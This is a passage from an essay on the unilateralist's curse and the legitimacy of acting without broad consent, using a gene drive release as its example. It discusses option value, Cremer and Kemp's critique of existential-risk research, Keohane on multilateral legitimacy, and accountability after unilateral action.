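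According to Bostrom and colleagues, the physicist Joseph Rotblat noticed in 1939 that splitting uranium released more neutrons than it used up, so a chain reaction might produce an enormous explosion. He vowed to tell nobody, but when war broke out he told colleagues, because the Germans were probably working on a bomb. Bostrom and colleagues credit this disclosure with starting the British bomb project, though historians usually give more credit to a 1940 memorandum by Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls. Rotblat later left the American bomb project after concluding that he had overestimated the German threat and underestimated the chance that the United States would use the bomb offensively.

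His disclosure may have been a mistake, and nobody had authorized him either to disclose or to stay silent. If Germany had been close to a bomb, his silence could have been disastrous for people who never knew he had a choice.

### Whether irreversibility makes a difference

What economists call option value is a good reason to be more careful about irreversible steps. Suppose a group is 80 per cent sure that an initiative is worth +1 and thinks that otherwise it is worth −1. Going ahead now is worth 0.6 on average. If waiting a few years would settle the question but lose a tenth of the benefit, the group should wait, because it would then go ahead only if the initiative was good, for an average of 0.72.

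If the group could instead undo a bad initiative after a tenth of the harm, going ahead at once would be worth 0.78, which is better than waiting. Even when the initiative is irreversible, waiting is the worse choice if it loses half the benefit, because its value then falls to 0.4. If nobody expects to learn anything in the meantime, waiting only postpones the same decision.

Irreversibility therefore favours holding back when delay would do little harm and is likely to be informative. It also permanently deprives people who dislike a policy of their say, because they can't campaign to end it. On theories that base authority on equal standing, that is a serious loss even if the policy turns out well.

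But inaction can close off choices too. If a species dies out while governments argue about how to save it, later generations can't choose to save it. Anyone who takes the argument seriously should worry about permanently losing options, whether through acting or through blocking action. In the gene drive case, this still usually favours waiting, because people can release the mosquito next year but may never be able to recall it. But children will die during the wait, so whoever insists on it should have some idea of what they expect to find out.

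Christiano's account of treaties includes a duty that fits this well. He thinks the international community must pursue certain aims, such as avoiding environmental catastrophe and relieving severe poverty. A state may refuse to join a treaty that serves one of these aims only if it gives an adequate explanation. The explanation can be mistaken, but it must fall within the range of reasonable disagreement. A state fails this test if it contradicts the vast majority of scientific opinion, leaves others to do its share, or prevents a workable solution by insisting on a different one. Other states may then pressure it and, in some cases, coerce it.

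Christiano is writing about states, which have to answer to their citizens, and it would be dangerous to give a laboratory the permission to coerce that he gives states. His demand for an explanation can be applied to small groups more safely. A group that blocks a gene drive should have to explain why, as should a group that releases one.

### A small field that speaks for humanity

Researchers who study human extinction and other global catastrophes spend much of their time thinking about irreversible mistakes, and critics have asked who authorized them to advise the rest of humanity. Carla Zoe Cremer, then at the institute Bostrom directed, and Luke Kemp, then at a similar centre in Cambridge, raised this criticism in their 2021 paper *Democratising Risk*.

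Cremer and Kemp argue that a "techno-utopian approach" dominates the field. It combines the beliefs that people should use technology to become something more than human, that a world with more happy lives is better, and that effects on the distant future often matter most. They think few people hold all three. Their evidence is fairly thin. In one survey, less than a quarter of philosophers favoured consequentialism, the broader family of theories that includes the second belief, and in a 2007 survey of a transhumanist association, 90 per cent of the respondents were men. Still, most of the world's people probably don't hold all three beliefs.

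Cremer and Kemp also call the field elitist. They use the political theorist Hélène Landemore's definition of an elite as a group with decision-making power that a random draw from the population would be unlikely to produce. Most people in the field work in Oxford, Cambridge or the San Francisco Bay Area, and much of its money comes from billionaires. Cremer and Kemp anticipate the reply that scholars only explore ideas. They note that the field's ideas had appeared in a report by the UN Secretary-General and a speech by the British prime minister, and that a think tank was passing its advice to the British government.

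Influence is still different from power, since a government can ignore a philosopher. Cremer and Kemp have a stronger argument about how a government might use the advice. They describe a "stomp reflex", in which rulers respond to a threat by taking emergency powers and then keep them. One study they cite found that more people died in natural disasters where governments had more emergency powers, even after allowing for how severe the disasters were. Governments with extensive emergency powers may also be worse at building safe houses, so the powers may not have caused the deaths. Rulers could use fear of extinction to justify more extreme measures than they could justify with a flood.

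Cremer and Kemp's main example is Bostrom's own 2019 article, *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*. It considers technologies so destructive that one person could devastate civilization, and describes constant worldwide surveillance, with everyone wearing cameras and microphones, as a possible protection. Some readers take this as a thought experiment. Cremer and Kemp reply that the article appeared in a policy journal with a list of policy implications.

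Surveillance like this would remove the unilateralist's curse, because only one actor would still be free to act. Everyone would then depend on the judgment and goodwill of whoever ran the system, as they would after a pivotal act. Removing the curse is therefore not enough to make an actor legitimate, since a competent world dictator could also remove it.

Cremer and Kemp want assemblies of ordinary citizens to discuss and approve the field's policy recommendations before anyone carries them out. They argue that varied groups solve problems better than uniform ones, and that voters are unlikely to accept a large risk of their own deaths for the sake of a distant utopia. Kemp, Xu and colleagues, in *Reply to Bhowmik et al*, make a similar proposal for assessments of catastrophic climate risk.

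Effective altruists responded in the comments on *Democratising Risk*, Cremer's post announcing the paper. One critic complained that the paper raised objections without looking for answers and ignored how hard it is to include future generations in a democratic process. The authors replied that they had meant to list unanswered questions, and that nobody expected the field's best-known works to deal with every possible counterargument. Another commenter thought direct democracy was a very bad way to run anything that needs to get things done.

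The point about future generations is a good objection to treating an assembly's verdict as final, but it does little to help the existing field, because future people didn't choose the field's members either. Someone who speaks for future people without being asked has a weaker claim than an assembly that at least represents the living.

William MacAskill also responded to the post, offering to pay for more critical work, and other funders said they wouldn't hold the paper against its authors. The replies were generous, but they left the same few people deciding which critics to fund. A citizens' assembly would have a milder version of this problem, since someone has to choose the question, the experts who brief the members and the options on the ballot. An assembly that heard only from gene drive researchers might approve a release it would have rejected after hearing from ecologists.

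### What it costs to ask everyone

*Against Multilateralism*, a 2019 essay, argues that requiring broad consent is usually the wrong way to control powerful people. According to the essay, people reasonably fear them, because technology and wealth let a few people act quickly and on a large scale without telling anyone. But requiring everyone affected to take part in a decision is slow and expensive, and it burdens harmless actions as much as harmful ones. The essay argues that modern trade and technology probably could not survive such a rule, since both constantly change the lives of strangers.

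The essay proposes other checks that mainly burden harmful actions. Laws can punish people who cause certain kinds of harm. Potential victims can protect themselves, for example by using locks, refusing to buy a product or leaving a bad employer. Contracts can give the people in charge a share of the benefits they produce for others. The public can still deliberate about the laws without having to approve every action under them.

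This is convincing for most of ordinary life, but each check gets weaker when the harm is global and irreversible. Suppose a company worth $1 billion sells a product with a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing $1 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $1 billion, but the company can't lose more than it owns, so it expects to pay only about $1 million. A fine or a lawsuit would hardly deter it. People can't protect themselves by moving away either, if the new mosquito has spread worldwide. A share of the benefits would encourage the company to go ahead.

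The essay also claims that action and inaction are not symmetrical, because living things must keep adapting to survive and are harmed by anything that reduces their general ability to act. This is a fair warning against a general habit of deference but a poor argument against restricting one irreversible technology, since a society that delays a gene drive for five years can still do almost everything else.

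The essay's best suggestion is to deliberate about rules in advance. A parliament could decide what evidence a laboratory needs before it may release a gene drive, and laboratories that met the standard wouldn't have to persuade the whole population each time. The residents would then have authorized the release through their representatives. But mosquitoes cross borders, and a parliament can't authorize a release on behalf of neighboring countries.

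A common defence of multilateral bodies is that deadlock is safer than hasty action. Keohane calls this too conservative. It assumes that the existing situation is tolerable, and it leaves out the fact that powerful states act alone when they feel threatened and a multilateral body won't help. He argues that a body that ignored a genocide or an epidemic would not be legitimate, however many countries belonged to it.

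He also denies that a state or an alliance can gain worldwide authority by claiming superior morality or knowledge, since people who don't share its beliefs have no reason to accept the claim. He proposes that a global body must represent all valid interests, be able to act decisively against severe threats (or at least not prevent others from acting), and use reliable knowledge that outsiders can criticize. The United Nations does reasonably well at including states, but less well at including people whose governments don't represent them. It is bad at acting decisively, and its record on knowledge is mixed.

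No existing body would pass all these tests, so Keohane compares institutions with the feasible alternatives. By that standard, five laboratories that vote have a better claim to act than one that acts alone, but a weaker claim than a regional body whose members answer to the people living among the mosquitoes. So the laboratories' claim depends partly on whether such a body exists and would consider their proposal.

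### Acting first and answering for it

An actor without authorization can still meet lesser standards, the least demanding of which is to give public reasons. A laboratory planning a release could publish its evidence, the objections it has received and its answers to them, as Christiano expects of a state that refuses to join an important treaty. This lets others look for mistakes, but it won't remove the curse by itself, because even the most optimistic actor, if honest, will usually have a reasonable explanation. When reasons are too dangerous to publish, the actor could at least present them in confidence to people who don't already agree.

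Making the initiative reversible does more. Scientists have proposed gene drives that would fade out after some generations, so a laboratory could start with one of those in a single isolated area. If the trial went badly, the damage would be limited. The trial would also affect few enough people that the laboratory could ask their permission. A permanent drive that might cross a continent would need permission from more people than any laboratory could ask.

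Accountability requires a standard for judging the actor, information about what the actor did, and penalties for falling short. Keohane suggests how this might work for military action. Before using force, the leader of a coalition would agree explicitly with the Security Council on the threat and the political aims. The leader would also accept conditions for afterwards, such as giving UN inspectors immediate access and paying damages for violations of the laws of war. Keohane proposed this partly because authorizing force without such terms would give the coalition a blank cheque.

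Sometimes there is no time for an agreement, or a veto prevents one. Keohane notes that effective UN operations in Bosnia and Kosovo depended on military action by the United States in 1995 and NATO in 1999, which the UN authorized only afterwards. Such cases can seem to justify letting anyone act in an emergency if they accept a later review.

Under the unilateralist's curse, the prospect of a later review has the least effect on the people who most need deterring, because they are the surest of being proved right. Suppose an actor would face a penalty of 100 if a review went against them. If the true chance of a good review is 40 per cent, the expected penalty is 60, but an optimist who puts that chance at 90 per cent expects a penalty of only 10. Reviewers also tend to forgive reckless decisions that happen to turn out well. They would do better to judge the actor on the evidence available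 at the time and on whether the actor looked for people who disagreed.

An emergency measure should lapse after a set time unless a wider group votes to continue it, because, as Cremer and Kemp observe, temporary powers often become permanent. A simple majority would be a better test than unanimity, which would end too many useful measures. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers expecting to go to prison and knowing that a court would judge him, whereas a government that declares an emergency and then controls the review accepts very little outside judgment.

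Being held to account afterwards helps little when a step can't be undone. If a laboratory releases a harmful permanent gene drive, punishing it won't remove the modified mosquitoes from the wild. The case for acting first and answering later is therefore weakest for irreversible choices, unless waiting would cause a loss that is as large and as permanent. A laboratory with the only cure for a fast-moving plague might be excused for acting first on those grounds. A laboratory working on malaria probably has time to ask the governments and communities concerned, but it can reasonably ask for an answer by a fixed date, since more people die with each year of delay.
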